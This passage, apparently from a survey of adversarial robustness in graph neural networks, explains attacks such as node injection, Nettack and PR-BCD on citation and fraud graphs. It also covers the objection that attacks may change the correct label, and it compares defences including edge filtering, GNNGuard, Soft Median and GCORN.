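| Cora | 5% | 41.6 | 33.3 | 28.3 |
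| Citeseer (73.4%) | 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Citeseer | 5% | 8.9 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Pubmed (83.0%) | 1% | 6.3 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| Pubmed | 5% | 35.5 | 29.4 | 20.1 |

With 1% new nodes, PEA did less damage than the best existing attack on all three networks, and less than random edge weights. With 5%, it did the most damage on Cora and Pubmed, but random weights came fairly close. Most of the damage seems to come from being able to weight the edges, and less from the eigenvector.

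This freedom is valuable because the budget limits the sum of squared edge weights. For Cora, the budget is about 4.9 per new node, which allows roughly five ordinary edges or 2,700 edges with a weight of 0.043 each. The weights of those 2,700 edges add up to about 115. A new node can therefore connect to almost the entire network within the budget, although it would far exceed a limit on the number of edges.

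Kohli and Sikdar also considered software that expects the user to supply the normalised matrix. An attacker who can write directly into that matrix avoids the division by degree. In this setting, adding two nodes lowered accuracy on Cora by 59.2 points, to 27.7%, and adding 270 lowered it no further. The F1 score, averaged over the seven topics, fell to 6.2%. A model that assigned every paper to one topic and was right 27.7% of the time would get the same F1 score, so the attack probably made the model assign all papers to a single topic.

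This result depends on the program accepting any matrix it receives. Citation networks have no fractional edges, so a check that rejects them would stop this form of PEA. Kohli and Sikdar recommend such filtering, and they also describe a version of the attack that uses only whole edges. In traffic forecasting, weighted edges are normal, so a program cannot reject an edge for having a fractional weight.

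## What the attack experiments do and do not establish

When an attacker alters a few pixels of an image, a person can check that it still shows the same object, so a changed prediction is clearly an error. A person can't check an altered graph this way, because edges are evidence about a node's label, and enough new ones may shift that evidence towards another label. Nettack's budget allows $d+2$ changes to a target with $d$ edges, so a paper with four edges can gain six more, all to papers on another topic. A model that then predicts the other topic may be using the graph correctly.

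A changed prediction shows a weakness in the GCN's aggregation only if the evidence in the altered graph still favours the original label. If it favours the wrong label, any classifier that makes good use of edges will give the wrong answer, so the attack reveals no particular weakness in aggregation. The attacker still gains in that case, because a false citation doesn't change what a paper is about, and a fraudster who acquires honest-looking connections escapes detection.

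### A random graph with a known best prediction

Nobody knows the best possible prediction for an altered version of Cora, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues used artificial graphs in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They generated them with the contextual stochastic block model, which builds a graph one node at a time. It gives each node one of two labels with equal probability, draws the node's features from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the label, and connects the node to each earlier node with probability $p$ if their labels match and $q$ if they differ.

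With 1,000 nodes, $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, a node has on average 3.2 edges to its own class and 0.7 to the other, almost the same as in Cora. The distance between the two centres, $K$ standard deviations, determines how informative the features are.

The task is to label one additional node when the labels of all the others are available. Since the rules that generated the graph are known, Bayes' theorem gives the most probable label, and no classifier can be right more often. If both classes are the same size, the log-odds in favour of class 1 are

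$$F+1.44\,(n_1-n_0),\qquad 1.44\approx\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

where $F$ is the evidence from the node's own features, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count its neighbours in each class. On average, the features contribute $K^2/2$ in favour of the true class. That is 0.5 for $K=1$, about a third of what one edge contributes, and 12.5 for $K=5$, nearly as much as nine edges.

Suppose a node has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, with average features at $K=1$. The log-odds for the correct class are 3.38. Adding two edges to the other class lowers them to 0.50, and adding a third lowers them to −0.94. Three added edges are therefore enough to make the prediction wrong, although the node started with four.

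Gosch and colleagues added edges from each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the best prediction changed. The first row of the table shows the highest accuracy a classifier can reach using features alone, and the other rows show the percentage of nodes whose correct label changed.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
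| 1 edge added | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At $K=1$, an attacker who uses a full budget of degree plus two changes the correct label of almost every node, so a model that resisted every such attack would almost always be wrong. This objection is much weaker when the features are very informative, as at $K=5$.

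It is hard to say which column best describes a real citation network. In Kipf and Welling's test on Cora, using the edges raised accuracy by about 26 points, close to the 23 points that the best classifier gains from edges at $K=1$. But Kipf and Welling trained on only 140 labels, which probably made the words look less informative than they are.

Nettack's test on the degree distribution doesn't solve the problem. In the four-paper graph, $b$ and $t$ contain "neuron" and $a$ and $m$ contain "theorem". Replacing the edges $b$–$t$ and $a$–$m$ with $b$–$a$ and $t$–$m$ leaves every degree unchanged, but every edge now connects papers on different topics. Gosch and colleagues also ran Nettack with and without the test on random graphs whose degrees follow a power law, and the results hardly differed.

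### Over-robustness

Comparing a model with the best classifier distinguishes two kinds of failure. Suppose the model classifies the original graph correctly, and an attack then alters the graph. The altered graph is a true adversarial example if the model's prediction changes but the best classifier's does not. The model is over-robust if it keeps its prediction when the best classifier's changes.

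To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes each prediction survives, divide by the node's degree and average over all nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop counting once the correct label changes. Over-robustness is the fraction by which the second average is lower than the first. For example, if a prediction survives four changes but the correct label changes at the third, only the first two count, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

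The table gives this share as a percentage when the attacker can make as many changes as the target has edges. The weak attack connects the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own.

| Model | Weak: $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | Nettack: $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 35.6 | 30.7 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 19.2 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
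| GAT | 29.2 | 26.6 | 15.7 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 26.8 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| Label propagation | 13.7 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GCN, then label propagation | 20.9 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A network that uses only features never changes its prediction when edges change, so it counts as perfectly robust in a conventional test. Under the weak attack, the GCN is almost as over-robust as this network, meaning that its prediction often stays the same when similar-looking neighbours from the other class change the correct answer. Under Nettack, the GCN's prediction usually changes sooner, so little over-robustness remains. An attack that takes its gradients from the GCN itself leaves even less, 3.9% at $K=1$.

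A low score does not by itself prove that the GCN made errors, because a model that changed its prediction exactly when the evidence changed would score zero. However, Gosch and colleagues conclude that the usual budgets include both true adversarial examples and graphs whose correct label has changed.

The strength of the attack also affects comparisons between models. When the attack added random edges to the other class, label propagation looked like the least robust method by a wide margin, but after correction for changed labels it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. With strong attacks, the correction left the rankings largely unchanged, so those comparisons are more trustworthy.

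In this setting, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that the best classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. However, a classifier with neither is not necessarily the best. One that always gives the opposite of the best answer also has none, because both definitions require a correct prediction on the original graph.

### How much the real graphs resemble the model

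In the random graphs, the number of changes that the best prediction survives grows in proportion to a node's degree. When $K$ is at most 3, the average number rarely exceeds the degree. Predictions on real citation networks can survive far more changes. Gosch and colleagues repeatedly connected each target to similar nodes from one wrong class, up to 128 of them, and recorded when the GCN changed its prediction. With 20 labelled papers per class, predictions for nodes with a single edge stayed the same through more than 40 additions on average on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed. Most predictions on Pubmed seemed to stay the same even after all 128.

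These averages count the edges needed to reach the hardest wrong class, so they show the upper end of a GCN's resistance. They also don't prove over-robustness, since no best classifier is available for these networks. If a paper's words are enough to determine its topic, even 40 misleading citations should leave the prediction unchanged. Gosch and colleagues therefore only conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. Their evidence is that label propagation, trained with many more labels, was nearly as accurate as the GCN (84.0% compared with 87.1% on Cora-ML), but fewer than half as many added edges were enough to change its prediction.

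### Which attacks survive the objection

The objection applies least to attacks that change a single edge. In the random graphs, one added edge changes the correct label for 2% to 11% of nodes when $K$ is between 0.5 and 3. In the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues, one added edge changed the prediction for about 80% of the nodes in Cora. The graphs differ, and some of those nodes were already misclassified, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

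In a GCN, one unusual neighbour can also outweigh many ordinary ones. It shouldn't, because in the block model every neighbour from the wrong class counts equally against the current label, whatever its degree or features.

The comparison is less clear for weaker attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes a simple baseline that chooses edges using node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. With one edge, it changed 13% of the GCN's predictions on Cora and 15% on Citeseer, only slightly more than changed evidence alone could explain. The more elaborate attacks changed 26% to 32% on Cora and 23% to 35% on Citeseer.

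High-degree targets are useful for the same reason. If a node has many neighbours on its own topic, a few changes cannot outweigh that evidence, so an attack that succeeds with only a few must exploit the model. This argument requires a budget that is small relative to the node's degree. Nettack succeeded against nodes with over 100 edges, but it made more changes than the nodes had edges, so this result does not show that it exploited the model.

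The formula for the log-odds contains only the target's own features, its own edges and its neighbours' labels. Altering a neighbour's features, or an edge between two other nodes, therefore leaves the correct answer unchanged in the block model, and any prediction that changes as a result is an error. Gosch and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which depends on knowing the neighbours' labels. In Cora most labels are missing, so a neighbour's words are evidence about its topic and, indirectly, about the target's. That evidence weakens with distance. In the block model, about 81% of a node's neighbours share its label, but a node two steps away, through an unlabelled neighbour, shares it only about 69% of the time. Attacks from two hops away are therefore less likely to have changed the correct answer, but on these networks that possibility cannot be ruled out.

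The same objection applies to global attacks, which share one budget across the graph. A budget of 5% of Cora's edges allows 263 changes, and an attacker could use them to replace all the neighbours of a few papers. But that would affect only a small part of the network, so a large fall in overall accuracy must come mostly from fewer changes per node.

### Attacks on graphs with millions of nodes

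Small citation networks might also be misleading because of their size. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked networks of up to 111 million nodes. Earlier attacks computed a derivative for every possible edge, and a full table of node pairs for the largest network, Papers100M, would take 49 petabytes.

Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a small random block of possible edge changes at a time. It assigns each change in the block a probability of being made, adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps, and scales them back whenever the expected number of changes exceeds the budget. It then replaces the least promising changes with new random ones. After many rounds it stops replacing changes, refines the remaining probabilities, and uses them to sample which changes to make. Memory use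 depends on the block size instead of the number of node pairs, so 11 gigabytes were enough even for Papers100M.

Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier global attacks wasted much of their budget because they maximised the cross-entropy, which keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. In a two-class problem, lowering the true class's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 2.3, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 raises it by only 0.4, although only the second change produces a new error. They showed that using losses that favour nodes close to the decision boundary could double the damage. Some earlier experiments therefore made GCNs look more robust than they were.

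For attacks on single nodes, the budget is a fraction of the target's degree. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on a GCN after training. Ogbn-arxiv is a citation network with 40 classes.

| Network | Nodes | Quarter of the degree | Half | Equal to the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 38 | 65 | 96 |
| Citeseer | 3,300 | 42 | 66 | 85 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 169,300 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

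The first of these budgets largely avoids the changed-label objection. Gosch and colleagues report that papers in ogbn-arxiv have 13.7 edges on average, of which 9.0 lead to papers in the same class. A paper with 20 edges in this proportion has 13 to its own class and 7 to others. Adding five edges to other classes leaves 13 against 12, and deleting five from its own class leaves 8 against 7. In both cases, most of the paper's neighbours still belong to its own class.

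A quarter of the targets were the nodes that the model classified correctly but with the least confidence, and the evidence for their class may have been only slightly stronger than the evidence for another. These nodes could account for much of the 38% on Cora-ML, but not for the 92% on ogbn-arxiv.

On Papers100M, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time when the number of edges they could change was limited to a quarter of the target node's degree. The attacked model, PPRGo, replaces repeated message passing with a single weighted sum over the most relevant nodes, so the result is about aggregation in general rather than the GCN layer in particular. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a neural network that ignores edges.

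A large graph therefore does not protect these models. It may even help the attacker, since it offers more unusual nodes to connect to, but the larger graphs also differ from the smaller ones in other ways, such as the number of classes. All these attacks are white-box and assume that the attacker knows the true labels.

### Which targets, and what the attacker must know

Most experiments on single nodes choose their targets as Zügner and colleagues did, half by margin and half at random. Such a list contains few well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* argues that this inflates success rates, and includes the nodes with the highest and lowest degrees among its targets. Neither selection represents the whole network, so a 30% success rate on either does not mean that an attacker could change 30% of all predictions.

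Poor tuning can also distort results, since an attack may look strong only because the attacked model was poorly trained. The benchmark therefore tunes both the attacked model and the surrogate on validation data for each split. It also finds that many published attacks scale poorly to large graphs.

Geisler and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge because a defender may want to know the worst case. That is reasonable, but the assumption is a poor basis for estimating how often real attackers will succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a worst-case analysis of edge changes can be overly pessimistic because it leaves out how the model behaves on all other inputs. Their average over typical features is the better measure for accidental errors in the data, but the worst case matters more when someone is searching for the most damaging edge.

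Attackers can edit edges more freely in some applications than in others. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* notes that a real attacker may be unable to rewrite arbitrary edges, so robustness is a central concern in some fields and more theoretical in others.

### Evidence from fraud detection

Fraud detection is a natural test of these attacks because criminals control some of the edges and have a motive to evade the model. But there is little evidence from systems in live use. The citation experiments, the sensor-network attacks and the most recent attacks on money-laundering detectors all ran on stored data.

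*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which accounts are nodes and each payment is a separate edge. Two accounts often make several payments to each other, which an ordinary adjacency matrix would merge into one entry. The attack therefore uses a table with one column per payment, so it can change one payment without changing the others between the same accounts. It can redirect a payment to a new recipient but cannot change the sender or the total number of payments. It also includes a penalty for changing the numbers of two-account and three-account payment loops in the whole network, since a bank could monitor those counts.

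The optimised attacks reduced detection performance substantially more than simpler changes did, on both synthetic and realistic datasets. The models were multigraph versions of GIN and PNA, a design that combines several aggregators such as the mean and maximum. The result is evidence that message passing is vulnerable in this setting, but the experiments did not test a GCN.

The attacker in these experiments is much stronger than a typical money launderer. It knows the model's weights, the entire payment network and the true labels, and it can redirect any payment, including those between strangers. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may lack this knowledge and control, and say the setting gives a conservative estimate of robustness.

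The changed-label objection may apply here too, because the attack's objective keeps the original labels. If an account is labelled as part of a circular flow of money, redirecting one payment could break the circle and make the label wrong. Preserving the number of short loops in the whole network does not prevent this, because a new loop elsewhere can replace the broken one.

Injecting nodes is closer to what criminals can do. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies attacks in which groups of fraudsters inject nodes to mislead a detector about several targets at once. To estimate the risk to a working bank, a test would have to limit the attacker to its own accounts and payments, hide the model and labels from the attacker, count the cost of each change, and check that the altered scheme still launders the money.

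## Defences that filter or reweight neighbours

A defence can limit a hostile node's influence by deleting suspicious edges before the model aggregates, or by lowering the weight of unusual neighbours during aggregation. It can also give more weight to a node's own features, or train the model so that a change of a given size has less effect.

Papers that propose these defences usually test them against a fixed attack computed on an ordinary GCN. An adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the particular defence, can give very different results for the same model.

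### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues found that attacks tend to connect a target to papers with different words. As a defence, they first tried letting the model learn a weight for each edge. They used Nettack on one Cora-ML paper that a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence. After the attack, the GCN gave a wrong class a probability of 0.998. When they trained it on the same altered graph with learnable edge weights, it gave the correct class a probability of 0.912. The learned weights were low for most edges between papers with few words in common.

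Learning a weight for every edge adds many parameters, so one defence uses a fixed rule instead. Before training on a citation graph, it computes the Jaccard index for each pair of connected papers and deletes the edge if the index is 0, meaning that the papers share no words.

In the four-paper graph, the rule deletes the genuine edge between $t$, a "neuron" paper, and $a$, a "theorem" paper. This raises the two-layer margin of $t$ from 0.371 to 1. If an attacker connects $t$ to $m$, the other "theorem" paper, the rule deletes that edge too, so the attack has no effect.

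Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each network, changing the graph before training. The table shows the percentage of these nodes that the model then classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML: no filter | Cora-ML: filter | Citeseer: no filter | Citeseer: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| Derivative of the prediction | 0 | 77.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
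| Integrated gradients | 0 | 75 | 2.5 | 80 |

The filter barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy. Training took a few seconds longer. But the filter needs informative features, so it cannot protect a network such as Polblogs, which has none.

None of the four attacks was designed to evade the filter. An attacker who knows the rule can choose a paper on another topic that happens to share one common word with the target. If both papers contain 20 words, the index is 1/39, and the edge stays. The attacker can also create the overlap by adding a word to a paper. In the four-paper graph, adding "neuron" to $m$ raises its index with $t$ to 0.5, so a new edge between them survives. The margin of $t$ then falls from 1 to 0.593 but stays positive, because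 the added word is also evidence for the correct class. A single shared word weakens the attack considerably here because the vocabulary has only two words, but hardly weakens it when the vocabulary has 1,433.

The filter also lets an attacker delete an edge by changing a word. If the attacker removes "neuron" from $b$, then $b$ and $t$ no longer share any words, so the defender deletes the helpful edge between them.

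### Simplifying or relearning the graph

SVD-GCN needs no features to clean the graph. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns and gives each one a strength, its singular value. The defence keeps the $r$ strongest patterns,

$$A\approx A_r=U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top,$$

and passes $A_r$ to a GCN. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the reason for this design was that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weaker patterns.

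The approximation also alters the genuine edges. For the four-node graph with $r=2$, it gives the following values.

| Pair | Original entry | Entry in $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ and $b$ | 1 | 0.724 |
| $t$ and $a$ | 1 | 1.171 |
| $a$ and $m$ | 1 | 0.724 |
| $b$ and $m$ | 0 | 0.447 |

The middle edge becomes stronger, the outer edges become weaker, and a connection appears between the two ends of the chain. The result is also generally dense, so a graph with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges can turn into a table with more than six million nonzero entries.

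SVD-GCN's benefit varied widely between datasets in tests by Abbahaddou and colleagues, who let attackers change 10% of the edges. After Metattack, it scored 82.1% on Pubmed, compared with 60.7% for an ordinary GCN. On Cora-ML, it scored 71.3%, below the GCN's 73.1%. The gap on Cora-ML was wider under DICE, a heuristic attack that connects different communities, where SVD-GCN scored 58.7% and the GCN 78.3%.

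ProGNN learns a replacement graph $S$ while it trains the GCN. It starts from the observed graph and adjusts $S$ so that the GCN classifies the labelled nodes well, $S$ stays close to the observed graph, and connected nodes have similar features. It also subtracts one constant from every singular value of $S$ and another from every entry, setting anything that would become negative to zero. These steps favour a low-rank graph with few edges. The method is slow because it repeats the singular value decomposition throughout training.

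### GNNGuard and RGCN

GNNGuard recomputes the edge weights before every layer, using the current embeddings instead of only the original words. It measures similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The code released with the method differs somewhat from its published formulas. As *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes the code, the weights come from these steps:

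1. Give each edge a weight equal to the cosine of the two nodes' vectors, and delete the edge if the cosine is below 0.1.
2. Divide each node's weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.
3. Add a self-connection with weight $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours left, and replace every nonzero weight $x$ with $e^x$.
4. Mix the result with the weights from the previous layer, in a proportion that the model learns, and apply the usual GCN normalisation.

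Suppose an attacker connects $t$ to a new node containing both "neuron" and "theorem". GNNGuard deletes the edge between $t$ and $a$ because their cosine is 0. The cosine is 1 for $b$ and 0.707 for the new node, so their weights after the second step are 0.586 and 0.414. Exponentiation turns these into 1.797 and 1.513. The new node has 84% of the weight of $b$, although half of its words are misleading.

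The third step always narrows the differences in this way, because it turns weights between 0 and 1 into weights between 1 and 2.72. The smooth weighting can therefore only moderately reduce a neighbour's influence, and much of the protection must come from the cut-off at 0.1. That cut-off has the same weakness as the Jaccard filter, because an attacker can look for neighbours just above it.

RGCN represents each feature of a node by a mean and a variance instead of a single number. It multiplies a feature with variance $v$ by $e^{-\gamma v}$ before passing it on, where $\gamma$ is a constant, so uncertain features count for less. This helps only if hostile messages have a high variance, and an attacker who knows the model can search for messages with low variance.

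### Soft Medoid and Soft Median

Robust aggregation depends on where each neighbour's vector lies relative to the others. A plain median resists outliers, but it uses little of the information in the remaining vectors and provides little gradient for training. Softened versions use a weighted average that gives less weight to vectors far from the centre.

The medoid of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest total distance to all the others. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann's Soft Medoid gives every input some weight, but gives most to those near the medoid. Without the edge weights, its formula is

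$$\sum_i s_ix_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_k-x_j\rVert\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and a very low one gives the medoid. The formula compares every pair of inputs, so it computes 4,950 distances for a node with 100 inputs.

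The Soft Median needs only 100 distances in that case, since it measures each input's distance from the median. Let $\operatorname{med}_v$ be the median of the inputs at node $v$, computed separately in each position and taking the edge weights into account, and let $p$ be the length of the vectors. The weight of neighbour $u$ is proportional to

$$\hat A_{vu}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_u-\operatorname{med}_v\rVert}{T\sqrt p}\right).$$

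The model then rescales the weights so that their total is the same as before.

Take the inputs 1, 1 and 1 with equal edge weights, and let an attacker add a fourth value.

| Aggregation | Output if the added value is −4 | Output if it is −4,000 | Lowest output the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.25 | −999.25 | No limit |
| Soft Median, $T=10$ | 0.16 | 1.00 | −0.10, with a value near −10 |
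| Soft Median, $T=1$ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89, with a value near −0.1 |

The most extreme value does the least damage to the Soft Median. The most harmful neighbour is far enough from the centre to shift the output but close enough to keep some weight. With $T=10$, such a neighbour still changes the predicted class. A fixed attack that selects extreme neighbours, because they work well against a mean, would therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

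The full defence, Soft-Median-GDC, also replaces the graph before aggregating. For each node, it weights other nodes by a random walk that returns to the starting node with probability 0.15 at each step, and keeps the 64 highest weights. A paper with two citations can then have dozens of inputs, so one hostile neighbour is a smaller share of them. However, more distant nodes also become direct inputs, whether they are genuine or hostile.

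### Keeping a node's own features apart

GraphSAGE gives a node's own vector a separate weight matrix, so an added neighbour does not automatically reduce the node's own contribution. With every trained weight at 1, attaching a node with feature −4 to $t$ makes the one-layer GCN output −0.522. GraphSAGE outputs $1+(1+1-4)/3 = 0.333$, so its predicted class stays the same. The attacker would need a feature value below −5 to change it.

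Homophily determines how much this separation can help. Suppose every feature is 1 or −1, the node's own feature is correct, and a share $h$ of its neighbours agree with it. If the model gives the node itself a fixed share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the output in favour of the correct class is

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)(2h-1).$$

In a homophilous graph, the share of neighbours that agree with a node, $h$, starts high, so an attacker has to lower it by adding edges to other classes or removing edges within the class. If a node has four neighbours that all agree with it, six opposing neighbours are enough to outweigh the five original inputs under a plain mean that includes the node. If the node's own weight $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.4, the attacker needs 21. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, no number is enough as long as features stay within these limits.

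The protection reduces accuracy on nodes whose own features are misleading. For these nodes the first term becomes $-\alpha$, and the neighbours correct the error only if $h$ exceeds $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, which is 0.625 for $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.833 for $\alpha=0.4$. In the version of Cora-ML that *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* uses, 80.4% of edges connect papers with the same label, so a typical neighbourhood could correct the error at $\alpha=0.2$ but not at 0.4. This matters on citation networks, where classifiers that use only a paper's words make many errors. GraphSAGE learns the balance during training, but training on a clean graph does not favour the balance that best resists attacks.

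Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AN-GCN*, go further and stop the trained classifier from reading edges at all. A generator network, trained against a graph convolutional discriminator, produces a substitute for the information about each node's position that a GCN would take from its edges. They report an accuracy of 82.7%, which they say beats the best existing GCN. Because the classifier doesn't read edges, an attacker gains nothing by changing them after training. This argument does not cover changed features or edges altered before training. The classifier also can't benefit from genuine new edges unless someone retrains it.

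### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For changes to the structure, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell\left(f_\theta(A',X),y\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $\Phi(A)$ for all graphs within the budget. The inner step finds a damaging graph, and the outer step adjusts the weights to classify that graph correctly. Training alternates between the two, so it requires a new attack at every step.

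Adversarial training is less straightforward for graphs than for images. If the attacker altered the graph before training, the defender can only search for perturbations around the altered version. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* warns that adversarial training might then reinforce the attack. It excludes the method from its tests partly for this reason and partly because an adaptive poisoning attack would have to compute gradients through every attack made during training.

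Testing on nodes that were present during training can also be misleading. A defender could save the clean graph and always predict from it, ignoring any graph supplied later. Every test-time attack would fail, even though the model had not learned to recognise bad neighbours. In the transductive setting, a model can achieve some of the same effect by memorising the test nodes' clean features and edges, which are available during training.

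The risk is larger with self-training, which uses the model's predictions for unlabelled nodes as additional labels. If those nodes include the test nodes, training directly rewards the model for repeating its predictions on the clean graph. Testing on nodes absent from training prevents this. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* attributes the gains previously reported for adversarial training to additions such as self-training.

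GRAND changes training without computing attacks. It randomly sets the features of some nodes to zero, spreads the remaining features along the edges, and feeds the result to an ordinary neural network. It repeats this several times and penalises the model when the predictions differ, so the model learns not to depend on any one node. For $K$ hops, the spreading step computes

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k X.$$

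The term with $k=0$ contains each node's own features unmixed. With $K=2$ in the four-node graph, $t$ has 54% of the weight in its own output, compared with 36% in the two-layer linear GCN. To change the class of $t$, the feature of $m$ would have to fall below −22 instead of −7. GRAND's resistance therefore comes partly from its architecture and partly from its random training.

### Near-orthonormal weights against feature changes

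GCORN, from Abbahaddou and colleagues, mainly addresses changed features, whereas most defences address changed edges. Their bound on a GCN's vulnerability contains the product of the norms of its weight matrices, so they push each weight matrix $W$ towards satisfying $W^\top W=I$, which means that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

The simplest version of their method repeats the step

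$$W_{k+1}=W_k\left(I+\tfrac12\left(I-W_k^\top W_k\right)\right).$$

If $W$ is the single number 0.5, three steps give 0.688, 0.869 and 0.975. If $W$ is a matrix, each step moves all its singular values towards 1. The model first scales the matrix so that the process converges, and repeats the steps in every forward pass during training. Higher-order versions add terms and come closer to the target at each step.

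An orthonormal matrix meets the bound's requirement only loosely, because the bound uses $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute values in a row. A 16 × 16 orthonormal matrix with entries of 1/4 and −1/4 has a norm of 4, so two such layers contribute a factor of 16. Smaller weights alone cannot explain any real gain in robustness either, because they shrink the margin along with the attack's effect. If GCORN helps, it is probably because its matrices amplify all directions by similar amounts, leaving an attacker fewer sensitive directions to exploit.

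Abbahaddou and colleagues also derive a bound for changes to the structure,

$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon\,\lVert X\rVert_2}{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2\left(1+L\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $\sigma$ the tolerated change in the output. With two orthonormal layers this is $3\epsilon\lVert X\rVert_2/\sigma$. Since $\lVert X\rVert_2$ tends to grow with the graph, the result can easily exceed 1 on a large network and is then uninformative.

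Clean accuracy on Cora barely changed. The table compares versions of GCORN with a GCN before and after adding random noise to the features.

| | GCN | GCORN, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 79.2 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy with noise (%) | 68.4 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Training time (seconds) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 10.9 |

The extra computation depends on layer width, not graph size, so training on ogbn-arxiv took 78.4 seconds instead of 77.8.

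A stronger test uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes gradient steps within the budget. The comparison below includes AirGNN, which adjusts how much each node keeps of its own features, and Parseval regularisation, an older method that encourages orthonormal weights. The figures are percentage accuracies after the attack on the features.

| Network | GCN | RGCN | AirGNN | Parseval | GCORN |
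|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 52.3 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Pubmed | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 67.5 | 63.6 | 55.7 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

Parseval regularisation achieves most of the gain on Cora, which suggests that the constraint matters more than how it is enforced. On ogbn-arxiv, GCORN's lead over the GCN is smaller than the variation between runs.

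After training, GCORN differs from an ordinary GCN only in its weights. It has no filter or threshold that could hide useful gradients, so a gradient attack computed on the trained model is already adaptive. Its white-box results are therefore more credible than results from transferring changes computed on another model.

The evidence that GCORN protects against altered edges is weaker. It had the best accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons, but on Pubmed after Metattack its accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard. Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested a combination of random feature noise and edge changes planned on a surrogate GCN. The undefended GCN kept an accuracy of 76.7% on Cora in this test, even though noise alone had reduced it to 41.7% at a fifth of the strength stated for the combined test. These results are hard to reconcile, so the combined test is poor evidence for any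 ranking of the defences.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) presents GCORN again and adds RobustCRF, a defence that can be applied to a trained model without changing its architecture or weights. RobustCRF assumes that graphs close to the input should lead to similar predictions. It corrects outputs that depart from this pattern using a conditional random field, which models how related predictions depend on each other. An attacker would presumably defeat it by finding an input for which the nearby graphs are also misclassified.

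### How a defence passes a fixed attack and fails an adaptive one

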